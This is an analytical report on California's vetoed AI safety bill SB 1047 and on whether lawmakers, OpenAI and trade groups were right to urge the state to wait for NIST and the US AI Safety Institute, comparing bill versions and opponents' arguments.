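# Calls for California's SB 1047 to Defer to NIST and the US AI Safety Institute

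## What was SB 1047, and which federal bodies was California asked to wait for?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive AI models. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In August, California members of Congress, OpenAI and several trade groups had urged the state to drop it. They argued, among other things, that the science of testing AI models for such risks was unfinished and that federal bodies should develop it. They chiefly meant the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department that writes measurement methods and voluntary guidance, and the US AI Safety Institute (the Institute),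 a new unit inside NIST.

Whether that was a good reason to wait depends partly on what the bill would have required of developers and what kind of work NIST and the Institute do.

### What the bill required

The bill covered very few models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model (adjusting it with further data) produced a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The statement that launched the bill, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, described a model above the main threshold as "substantially more powerful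 than any system that exists today".

The duties all concerned "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or conduct by a model under limited human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The definition excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

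A developer had to do most of the work before training began. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced hackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure for judging whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, explain how the tests allowed for later modifications to the model, and describe the conditions under which the developer would shut it down. The developer then had to follow the protocol, put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a redacted copy.

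The bill did not specify any tests or passing scores. Developers would choose their own tests and would have to take "reasonable care" in doing so. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, from the bill's supporters, explains this as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. This is the usual standard in American injury law. A court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill described each factor as "relevant but not conclusive".

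Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records of the tests detailed enough for third parties to repeat them. It could not legally release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. After release, it had to undergo a yearly outside audit and produce a yearly statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It also had to report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a critical failure of the developer's controls counted as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

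The Attorney General could sue over any violation and ask for a court order or damages. The largest fines applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or just over $10 million and $30 million for a model just above the cost threshold. Earlier drafts allowed broader penalties for failing to follow required safety practices before any harm had occurred, and Tech Policy Press's tracker entry on the bill lists the narrowing of these penalties among the mid-August amendments. Under the final text, a developer that neglected its safety protocol without causing such harm or an imminent threat could face a court order but not these fines.

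The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training covered models, and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. These provisions matter little for the argument about federal standards.

### The calendar

FastDemocracy's tracking page for the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists it as introduced on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly's appropriations committee approved it with amendments on 15 August, and the Assembly amended it on 19 and 22 August before passing it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August. (A release that day from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gives the vote as 49 to 15.) The Senate accepted the changes by 30 votes to 9 on 29 August, and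 the bill reached the governor on 9 September. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, one day before the deadline to sign or veto. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mentioned in passing that the US AI Safety Institute "is developing guidance" on national security risks.

If the governor had signed SB 1047, its duties would have taken effect in stages. According to CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, bills signed that season would take effect on 1 January 2025, except for urgency, tax and budget measures. SB 1047 was none of these. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early draft, has "Urgency: No" in its header, and the final text contains no urgency clause. Any duty without its own date would therefore have begun on 1 January 2025.

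| Date | What the final text would have started, or required by then |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | Safety and security protocol, shutdown capability, testing before release, reasonable care, incident reports, signed compliance statements; suits for court orders and damages |
| 1 January 2026 | Annual outside audits; fines tied to the cost of computing power; a nine-member state Board of Frontier Models |
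| 1 January 2027 | Deadline for the first state regulations on audits and on the computing threshold, and for the first state guidance on preventing critical harms |

California's own detailed guidance could thus have come as late as two years after the main duties took effect. Until then, developers would have had only the statute's text, their own judgment, and whatever other bodies had published, which is one reason it mattered how far the federal work had progressed.

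### What NIST does and does not do

NIST is the United States' national measurement institute. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it took its present name in 1988. NIST's archived *About Us* page describes it as a "non-regulatory" agency and lists atomic clocks, mammograms and cash machines among the things that rely on its work. IEEE's profile, *NIST*, explains that the agency does not regulate industries or enforce standards as mandatory rules. A 1995 law gave NIST the task of coordinating federal agencies' technical standards work with the private sector's, but *U.S. Standards System* notes that it has no control over the other agencies. A company that ignores NIST's advice breaks no law unless some other law refers to that advice.

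People arguing over SB 1047 often conflated evaluations and standards, both of which NIST helps produce. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. A standard is a document, usually agreed on by many parties, that specifies how to run such a test or what result is good enough.

A developer can run an evaluation without anyone's agreement. To test whether its model would help a novice make a pathogen, for example, it could give one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, have both write a plan, and ask biologists to grade the plans. But it has to decide how many volunteers to recruit, how much biology they should know, who does the grading, and how large a difference between the groups should stop a release. Two developers who decide these things differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.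 A standard would settle these choices in advance, so that a regulator could compare developers' results.

Evaluations can therefore exist for years before a standard does, and the complaint that "the science is not ready" is ambiguous. It could mean that the available tests fail to detect the danger, or that they detect it reasonably well but nobody has agreed on a common method or a pass mark. The first problem is much more serious for a law like SB 1047, which lets developers choose their own tests.

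NIST's guidance falls between the two. Its best-known publication on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which NIST (2023) describes as a "voluntary resource" for organizations that want to manage the risks of their AI systems. There is no penalty for ignoring this sort of guidance, but legislatures and courts can give it legal force. A legislature can require companies to follow it, or only to take it into account, as SB 1047 would have done. When a judge or jury decides whether a company took reasonable care, published guidance is evidence of what careful companies do, even if no law required the company to follow it.

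### The executive order and the Institute

A further example comes from the document that gave NIST most of its AI work. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) published it two days later. The order gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to carry out a list of tasks, which put the deadline at 26 July 2024, about a month before the California legislature's final votes. NIST was to:

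- write a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like;
- write a companion to its existing framework for secure software development;
- launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- establish guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, with particular attention to "dual-use foundation models";
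- help to make testing environments available.

The order roughly defined dual-use foundation models as large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. SB 1047's critical harms involve much the same risks, so the federal work was at least concerned with the right ones.

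The third task is the closest to what SB 1047 would have required of developers. NIST had 270 days to launch an initiative on evaluating dangerous capabilities, but the order set no date for finishing the benchmarks. Even if NIST met the deadline, California could still have lacked a settled method for testing a model in the summer of 2024.

The order also gave legal weight to NIST guidance that had not yet been written. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing dual-use foundation models to report how those models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until that guidance existed, companies were to report the results of any red-teaming they had already done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and some other dangers. So the federal government itself had a way to impose a duty before the testing guidance existed, although reporting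 results is a lighter duty than taking reasonable care.

The Commerce Department announced the Institute on 1 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) reported that it would lead the government's evaluation of advanced models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers test beds for examining models' risks. The Institute existed to support the department's duties under the order, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, which named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director. It was part of NIST, a non-regulatory agency, and its announced tasks did not include licensing or enforcement.

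Much of the work was to go through a consortium of outside organizations, which would sign research agreements with NIST and contribute experts, models, data or facilities. Raimondo announced its creation on 8 February 2024, with more than 200 members, including AI companies, universities and civil society groups. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* gave its purpose as "establishing the foundations for a new measurement science in AI safety", which indicates that the work was at an early stage.

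Wiener presented SB 1047 to the public the same day. His office's statement promised that the bill "will carry AISIC's work forward in California, helping codify those best practices in statute", referring to the consortium by its acronym. Akin's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a law firm's note on the launch, went further than Wiener's office and described the bill as ensuring safety "via standards developed by the NIST USAISI", meaning the Institute. On 8 February the consortium had only just been formed and had no best practices to codify. Wiener's office also argued against leaving the matter to Washington, because Congress was "paralyzed" and the future of Biden's executive order was in doubt.

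## Who asked California to defer, and on what grounds?

Wiener complained that Congress was paralyzed, and opponents of SB 1047 answered that the executive branch was acting through NIST and the Institute. Business groups made this argument from March 2024. Members of Congress and OpenAI made their own versions of it in August, shortly before the legislature's final votes.

Those who asked California to defer wanted different things. Some asked it to wait until NIST had finished its work. Some asked for further study without saying who should do it. Others thought frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) was a matter for the federal government, no matter how good the science became. NIST's progress in 2024 is directly relevant to the request to wait for it, but much less relevant to the claim that states should stay out altogether.

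### Business groups and the first request to wait

On 26 March, California's chamber of commerce wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on behalf of a coalition of business groups, describing the safe development of AI as an issue that was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level" (CalChamber, 2024). The Commerce Department had announced the Institute's consortium less than seven weeks earlier, and NIST's main deadline under Biden's executive order was still four months away.

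The coalition went further in a letter of 8 May to the Senate Appropriations Committee, signed by ten groups including the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). The groups wrote that it would make "far more sense" to let NIST "complete its work first", and that California could then consider safety and security protocols tied to NIST's standards. No other opponent asked so plainly for California to wait for NIST. The coalition asked only for a delay, which left room for a California law once NIST was done.

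The coalition objected to the draft of 30 April, which differed a good deal from the final bill. Under that draft, a developer could claim an exemption from many of the duties if it could rule out that its model had, or came close to having, a "hazardous capability", such as making a biological weapon much easier to create. Before claiming the exemption, the developer had to "incorporate all applicable covered guidance", which included industry best practices. The coalition argued that these best practices were unclear because companies and others were still working out which models counted as highly capable. It said developers would have to guess, and could face heavy penalties if they guessed wrong.

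The draft would also have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office that would develop its own safety tests and benchmarks. The coalition feared that these would conflict with federal ones, and wanted the standards of NIST and of ISO, the international standards organization, to prevail. It also pointed to overlaps with the executive order, which had reporting rules for red-team tests and required developers of the riskiest models to notify the federal government when they trained one. The order directed federal agencies to work on identity checks for cloud computing customers, and the California draft had "similar but different" rules for these checks.

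Some of this was a fair objection to the May version of the bill, because a developer could have passed one set of official tests and failed the other. But the August amendments dropped the Division, and the final bill let developers choose their tests, so the risk of conflicting official tests was much smaller by the time the legislature voted. Some risk remained because the state could still issue guidance and regulate audits.

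The largest technology companies began to object openly in June. Meta wrote to Newsom's staff and leading lawmakers that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent, according to the newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Rob Sherman, the Meta vice president who signed the letter, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He added that there were no benchmarks for the kind of safety testing the bill called for, and that industry and governments were working together to decide which ones to use. This comes close to a call to wait for NIST, but Sherman wrote of "governments" in general, and the quoted passages don't ask California to leave the matter to the federal government.

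Google's published objections were about California's economy. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quoted Google's claim that the bill would make California one of the least favorable places in the world for the industry, and Meta's warning that it would deter innovation in the state. Meta did use the argument about missing standards, but the press quotations don't show either company arguing for federal responsibility. They are weak evidence that neither did, since reporters tend to quote the most striking lines of a letter.

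### Members of Congress

The most persistent critic in Congress was Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, she called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy" and the available standards, benchmarks and evaluations significantly underdeveloped (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

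Lofgren also claimed that the bill required firms to adhere to voluntary guidance from industry and NIST "which does not yet exist". She argued that a developer could not confidently determine whether its model could cause a critical harm, because nobody had yet produced standardized evaluations, and that the bill would therefore base the developer's liability on hypothetical guidance. Wiener disputed this reading of the bill.

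The rest of her letter had little to do with federal standards. She thought the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. She also worried that companies would stop releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, if they were liable for what other people did with them. She asked only that the legislature put the bill aside "for further study and consideration". She did not say that NIST should do the studying or that California should leave the subject to Congress.

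Two other well-known California Democrats publicly criticized the bill that month. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, agreed "wholeheartedly" that legislation was needed but feared that the bill as written would be ineffective. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". According to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024), she wanted California to lead in AI while protecting consumers, data and intellectual property, and thought the bill "more harmful than helpful" for that purpose. In the lines these outlets quoted, neither invoked NIST or asked the state to defer. Other opponents often quoted Pelosi, but mostly to show that prominent Democrats disliked the bill.

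Eight House Democrats from California urged Newsom in a 15 August letter to veto the bill if it passed. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* names them as Lofgren, Khanna, Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They argued that the bill's technical solutions relied on standards still in development, and that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". They also repeated Lofgren's complaint about hypothetical risks and doubted that developers could control what their users did. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* quotes them as admitting that it was "somewhat unusual" for sitting members of Congress to comment on a state bill.

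A committee of the State Assembly amended the bill the same day, so the eight members had been criticizing a text that was about to change. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, about the amended bill. They were more generous than before, crediting Wiener with "great improvements", welcoming the new public reporting requirements, and supporting the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. But they still thought the legislature should reject the bill in its current form.

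This letter contains the plainest call to defer. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that at times "state legislative bodies should defer to the federal legislative efforts", and gave the subjects of SB 1047 as an example. They knew this sounded odd coming from California Democrats, and pointed out that they had defended the state's privacy laws and its special status under the Clean Air Act against preemption, in which a federal law displaces a state one. No federal law existed to preempt SB 1047, so California would have held back voluntarily, in favor of a scheme that Congress was still proceeding "to formulate".

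They treated AI differently partly because someone could use it to make a chemical or biological weapon. They thought federal rules should prevent this by controlling the physical tools needed to build one. They argued that a California restriction would achieve little, because someone in another state could release a modified model and Californians could download it. They also argued that only the federal government could negotiate with other countries over AI, and that Congress had to weigh safety against the country's lead over China.

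These points support federal action on weapons and diplomacy, but they do not show that a state law would interfere with it. For example, a federal rule about the sale of laboratory equipment could operate alongside a California rule about testing models. The argument is stronger if SB 1047 would have damaged the national interest by driving development abroad, as Lofgren and Eshoo feared. Whether it would have done so is a separate question from whether federal agencies were ready to take over.

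The letter's signers wanted California to defer to Congress. They mentioned NIST mainly when describing their own record. They had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which they credited with leading to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and had worked to establish AI testbeds at the agency. They called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge", but they did not ask California to wait for NIST to solve it. The letter itself did not repeat Lofgren's claim that the bill required firms to follow NIST guidance. A memo on the amendments by the committee's Democratic staff accompanied the letter.

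Lofgren kept to this position after the veto. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she said the issue "should be handled at the federal level" and that Congress and the administration were both acting on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, soon pressed the members who had sought the veto to act on this view. The group asked them to lead on national AI policy, starting with the parts of SB 1047 they had said they supported, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

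### OpenAI and Anthropic

Two leading AI developers, both based in San Francisco, wrote about the bill on 21 August and came to different conclusions.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that regulation of frontier models had to be "shaped and implemented at the federal level" because AI is important for competitiveness and national security. He objected to making California's Attorney General and a new state board responsible for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which he thought federal agencies should manage. He named NIST and the Institute among those agencies, along with the National Security Council, the White House's science office and the defense and intelligence agencies.

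Few experts understand both frontier AI and a field such as biological weapons. Kwon also wrote that states competing with the federal government to hire them would "dilute the already limited expertise across agencies" and leave the country with a weaker and more fragmented policy. This is a reasonable worry about a state that sets up its own testing laboratory, but it applies less well to the final bill, under which developers would have done the testing. California would still have needed some experts to advise its Board of Frontier Models, write the audit rules and help the Attorney General judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Private auditors would have needed them too.

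In his letter, Kwon listed the federal government's progress: the executive order, international declarations on AI safety, AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, and several bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. He thought states could deal with matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help to build data centers and power plants. He did not argue that the science of evaluation was too immature for a law, or that SB 1047 relied on guidance nobody had written.

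OpenAI's Kwon compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government primarily regulates, and wrote that AI "needs to be regulated in the same way". So OpenAI was not asking California to wait for anything in particular. If Kwon was right, finished NIST standards would not have given California a reason to pass the bill a year later.

Anthropic's position had changed over the summer. On 23 July, Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee, that the company would support the bill only with substantial amendments. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) agreed with the other critics that the science was young, describing AI safety as "a nascent field where best practices are the subject of original scientific research". It offered its own experience as evidence. Its leaders had spent months writing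 the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for testing models and adding safeguards as the models became more dangerous, but they discovered many ambiguities in it when they first applied it to a product launch.

Anthropic worried that a state agency would prescribe the wrong safety practices and fix them in place before better ones were known. It therefore proposed removing the Frontier Model Division and most penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. Companies would have to publish a safety and security protocol and be honest about whether they followed it, but they would decide what was in it. If a weak protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability.

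In July, it appealed to federal authority to argue for changes to particular provisions, not for dropping the bill. It wanted to delete the identity checks on cloud customers because they duplicated existing federal requirements. It also wanted to exclude authorized military and intelligence operations from the definition of critical harm, because it thought they should be debated at the federal level.

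By 21 August the legislature had adopted many of these changes. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", although the company was not certain. He still had doubts about how the state would regulate auditors and about the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred.

Amodei conceded part of the federal argument. Anthropic (2024) wrote that, in theory, these risks "might be best handled at the federal level". But the company expected AI systems to develop capabilities open to serious misuse, perhaps in as little as one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time. Amodei also expected the Institute to develop non-binding guidance on national security risks, which California could use in its own regulations without leaving the whole subject to the federal government.

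Kwon and Amodei agreed that the federal government had expertise that California lacked. They disagreed about whether a federal law would come soon enough and whether a state could use federal expertise in the meantime, though Kwon did not discuss either point in his letter. He assumed that states would compete with federal agencies for experts, while Amodei pictured a state reading what those experts published.

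### The last appeals before the veto

Several trade groups wrote in the final weeks, mostly to Newsom. On 22 August, Tom Quaadman of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told him that the bill's requirements were "premature, and would duplicate the federal efforts". Quaadman did not say which federal efforts he meant or which of the bill's requirements they matched, so his claim of duplication is hard to check. He also warned that a patchwork of regulations could discourage the use of open-source models.

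CalChamber's coalition was more specific. In a leaflet asking Assembly members to vote no, CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), it insisted that "the federal government IS acting". It cited the Commerce Department's release in July of draft guidance from the Institute, meant to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of generative AI and dual-use foundation models. This argument is in tension with Lofgren's letter of 7 August, which had opposed the bill partly because NIST's guidance did not exist. The two are compatible if a draft is not yet guidance, but then the draft is also weaker evidence that the federal government had the matter under control.

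In August, the coalition called the Institute's documents draft guidance. After the bill passed, it suggested in its veto request of 6 September that California might adopt an executive order or a bill the following year, "perhaps building on the safety standards that were just released" by the Institute (CalChamber, 2024). The documents were drafts of voluntary guidance, not standards, so anyone who read only the September letter would have thought the federal work was further along than it was.

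The September letter otherwise left room for a later state law. Its 14 signatories addressed the presidential election, which was two months away and could decide whether Biden's executive order survived. They asked Newsom not to let "unknown outcomes of upcoming elections" push the state into a hasty decision, since California could still act the next year whoever won. This is a serious reply to the charge that waiting was reckless, but it addresses only the harm from delay. The coalition named no date or event that should end the wait.

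SIIA (2024) and the Consumer Technology Association had made the fullest case for the Institute a week earlier, in a letter to Newsom on 30 August, the day after the bill cleared the legislature. They argued that the bill assumed standards existed for measuring the risks of frontier models, which was "simply not the case". They said leading companies were already working with the Institute, and called this a sensible approach while measurement science and metrics "remain in their infancy". In their view, the Institute could develop the standards and bring together the experts and computing power needed to evaluate models, which would keep the approach uniform across the country and save California money.

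Many of these opponents cited one another, so much of their apparent consensus was repetition. Kwon quoted Lofgren's letter of 7 August and mentioned Pelosi. Quaadman cited Lofgren and Khanna, SIIA's letter linked to the one from the eight House Democrats, and CalChamber quoted Pelosi twice. On whether the science was ready, the trade groups made assertions in their letters but did not assess any test.

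Some critics suspected that industry had influenced the members of Congress. The American Prospect reported that the congressional letter echoed language and arguments from industry lobbyists, that Google was by far the largest donor to three of the representatives, and that Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team. The timing partly fits this suspicion, since the business coalition was pointing to federal work in March and Meta complained about missing standards in June, well before Lofgren wrote. But people who work on the same subject often arrive at the same argument, and Anthropic, which ended up mildly in favor of the bill, also thought the science was immature. The donations are a reason to check the members' claims carefully, but the claims could still be correct.

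### Five grounds for deferring

The letters contain five separate grounds for holding back, and they differ in what would count as an answer to them.

The most widely shared ground for deferring was that the science was immature. Hardly anyone on either side claimed that the methods for testing frontier models were mature, but the critics meant different things by immaturity. In early August, Lofgren mostly complained that nobody had standardized the evaluations, which could be true even if some of them worked. Meta claimed that there were no benchmarks at all for the tests in question, which was a stronger objection and more damaging to a bill that left the choice of tests to developers.

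The objection that SB 1047 relied on missing guidance is about the bill's text. The charge is that California planned to hold developers to documents that nobody had written. If the bill let developers comply without those documents, one can reject this charge and still accept that the science was immature.

The national security argument is that the federal government has knowledge and powers that states lack. Intelligence agencies know things about weapons programs that a state attorney general does not, and only the federal government conducts foreign policy. This would be true even if NIST had finished every test on its list. But it supports giving federal agencies some role more than it supports excluding the states, especially since NIST and the Institute could not enforce anything.

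Duplication and patchwork are usually mentioned together, but they are nearly opposites. A state law duplicates federal rules if it requires the same thing and creates a patchwork if it requires something different. Sending one test report to two governments adds some paperwork, but having to run two incompatible tests is a real problem for a company. Both complaints need a federal rule to compare the bill with, which in 2024 was mostly the executive order's lighter duty to report test results. If NIST had not yet written its testing guidance, California could not duplicate or contradict it, and the complaint was about conflicts that might arise later.

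Someone who wanted California to defer out of respect for Congress could still think that the science was ready and the bill was good, because their objection was about who should decide. Government Technology quoted Wiener as replying that, apart from a ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks".

The table shows who used which ground. "Partly" means that the writers touched on a ground without arguing for it. The entries for Meta and the eight House Democrats come from press quotations, so a dash there means only that the ground is absent from the quoted passages. The table omits Khanna and Pelosi because their quoted statements used none of the five grounds, and Google because its quoted lines concern California's economy. Anthropic never asked California to defer.

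| Opponent and date (2024) | Immature science | Missing guidance | National security | Duplication or patchwork | Respect for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalChamber's coalition, including SIIA, 8 May | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | – |
| Meta, June, quoted by the Washington Examiner | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Lofgren, 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
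| Eight House Democrats, 15 August, quoted by Roll Call | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | Yes |
| OpenAI, 21 August | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 22 August | Partly | – | – | Yes | – |
| CalChamber's coalition, floor alert, August | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association, 30 August | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
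| CalChamber's coalition, 6 September | – | – | Partly | Yes | – |

Most opponents made only half of the argument that California should wait because the science was unfinished and NIST or the Institute was the right body to finish it. Lofgren and Meta said that the science or the standards were missing, but did not ask the state to wait for a federal agency. OpenAI wanted federal regulation, but did not say that the science was missing. Only the coalition's letter of 8 May and the trade groups' letter of 30 August contained both halves, and SIIA signed both letters.

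NIST's progress could resolve only some of these objections. Immature science and missing guidance would no longer count against a state law once good tests and written guidance existed. Common federal standards would also make a patchwork of state rules less likely, if states adopted them. But NIST's work could not have resolved OpenAI's objection that regulating frontier models is a job for the federal government, or Lofgren and Eshoo's that the decision belonged to Congress.

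### Did the federal agencies ask California to wait?

Neither these letters nor the press reports on them mention a request from any official of NIST, the Institute or the Commerce Department that California delay or drop the bill. The opponents had good reason to cite one. Lofgren and Eshoo were well placed to know of any such request, since they told Rivas that their staff constantly discussed AI risks with experts at federal agencies, including the Commerce Department. Yet they presented the call to defer as their own conclusion, reached with the committee's staff. An official might still have made such a request in private, or in public without the opponents noticing.

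The nearest thing in the letters is a report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, which Lofgren cited on 7 August. As she summarized it, the agency advised against restricting access to models with widely available weights for now, and recommended that the government monitor them for emerging risks. That advice supports her worry about open-source models, but it does not address whether a state should require developers to test their most expensive models before release.

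## Did the bill require developers to follow NIST guidance that did not exist?

Lofgren told Wiener on 7 August that SB 1047 required firms to "adhere to" voluntary guidance from industry and NIST that did not yet exist. The bill almost certainly did not require firms to adhere to such guidance by then, although it had two months earlier. Her claim that the guidance did not exist was closer to the truth, since NIST had published only a draft on the most relevant risks.

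### The wording in each version

In the spring of 2024, the bill required developers to follow outside guidance, which it called "covered guidance". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, this included applicable guidance from NIST and from the Frontier Model Division, the state office in the early drafts. A developer that claimed an exemption for a harmless model had to "incorporate" this guidance, as the business coalition complained in May. A developer without an exemption had the heavier duty to "implement all covered guidance" before training. NIST calls its guidance voluntary, but the bill would have made it compulsory, including any guidance NIST had yet to write.

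The early drafts also gave NIST some influence over what a developer ought to have known. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A weakness counted as foreseeable if NIST, the Division, a testing body that either of them cited, or another developer of a comparable model had already identified it.

The legislature removed these provisions in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, includes a marked-up bill that strikes out both the exemption and the duty to implement covered guidance. It replaces them with a clause under which a developer "shall consider applicable guidance" from the Division, NIST and other reputable standard-setting organizations. The Assembly amended the bill two days after the hearing and again on 3 July. LegiScan's *Bill Texts*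 (2024) lists no further version until 19 August, so the July text was current when Lofgren wrote. That text very probably used the word "consider" too, since both the committee's draft and the final bill do.

The mid-August amendments abolished the Division and gave its main tasks to an existing state body, the Government Operations Agency. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists no amendment after 22 August, so the enrolled bill sent to the governor should match the August text apart from small corrections. The enrolled bill required developers to "consider industry best practices and applicable guidance" from the Institute, NIST, the Agency and other reputable standard-setting organizations. It placed a similar duty on operators of large computing clusters.

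| Version | What a developer had to do with NIST guidance | If NIST had published nothing relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts up to 5 June 2024 | Implement it, or incorporate it when claiming an exemption | Nothing to implement yet, but later guidance would have become compulsory |
| 3 July, the text before Lofgren | Very probably consider it | Nothing to consider; the developer still had to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety |
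| 22 August, after the Assembly's amendments | Consider it | Nothing to consider; the developer still had to take reasonable care |
| Enrolled bill | Consider it | The same as on 22 August |

The bill would have required developers to consider NIST guidance, so a developer that never opened a relevant NIST document would have broken the law. But it could have read the document, decided that another method suited its model better, and written down why. Missing guidance therefore did not make the bill impossible to obey, although it left developers with less help working out what their other duties meant.

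Lofgren's word "adhere" would be easier to defend if courts used voluntary guidance to judge developers' conduct. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, wrote to Wiener on 2 August that courts and regulators often use state guidelines "as indicators of what is or isn't reasonable", even if the guidelines lack the force of law (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). He was discussing guidelines that a California committee might issue for open-source models, but the point also applies to NIST's advice. A developer that departed from that advice would have wanted a good explanation. This is still well short of a requirement to comply, and no court could have faulted a developer for ignoring guidance that did not exist.

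The enrolled bill did make federal guidance binding on the state. It required the Agency to issue regulations for auditors and guidance on preventing critical harms by 2027, both consistent with whatever the Institute and NIST had published. If the federal bodies had published nothing, the Agency could have written its own rules. This largely met the business coalition's request in May that NIST's standards prevail over California's.

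### The supporters' replies

Wiener (2024) answered Lofgren on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He called several of her claims inaccurate. On the guidance, he disputed only whether it existed, and did not directly deny that the bill required firms to adhere to it. He could probably have settled that point by quoting the word "consider".

Wiener conceded that NIST "has not yet issued final guidance", but he pointed to a detailed NIST draft from July on the risks of dual-use foundation models and to safety commitments that the largest developers had made in Seoul. These gave developers some published thinking about good practice to consider, but they do not show that anyone had produced the standardized evaluations that Lofgren said were missing. Wiener also wrote of "standards issued by NIST", although the draft he cited was voluntary guidance.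 Some of the bill's opponents also blurred the distinction between standards and voluntary guidance.

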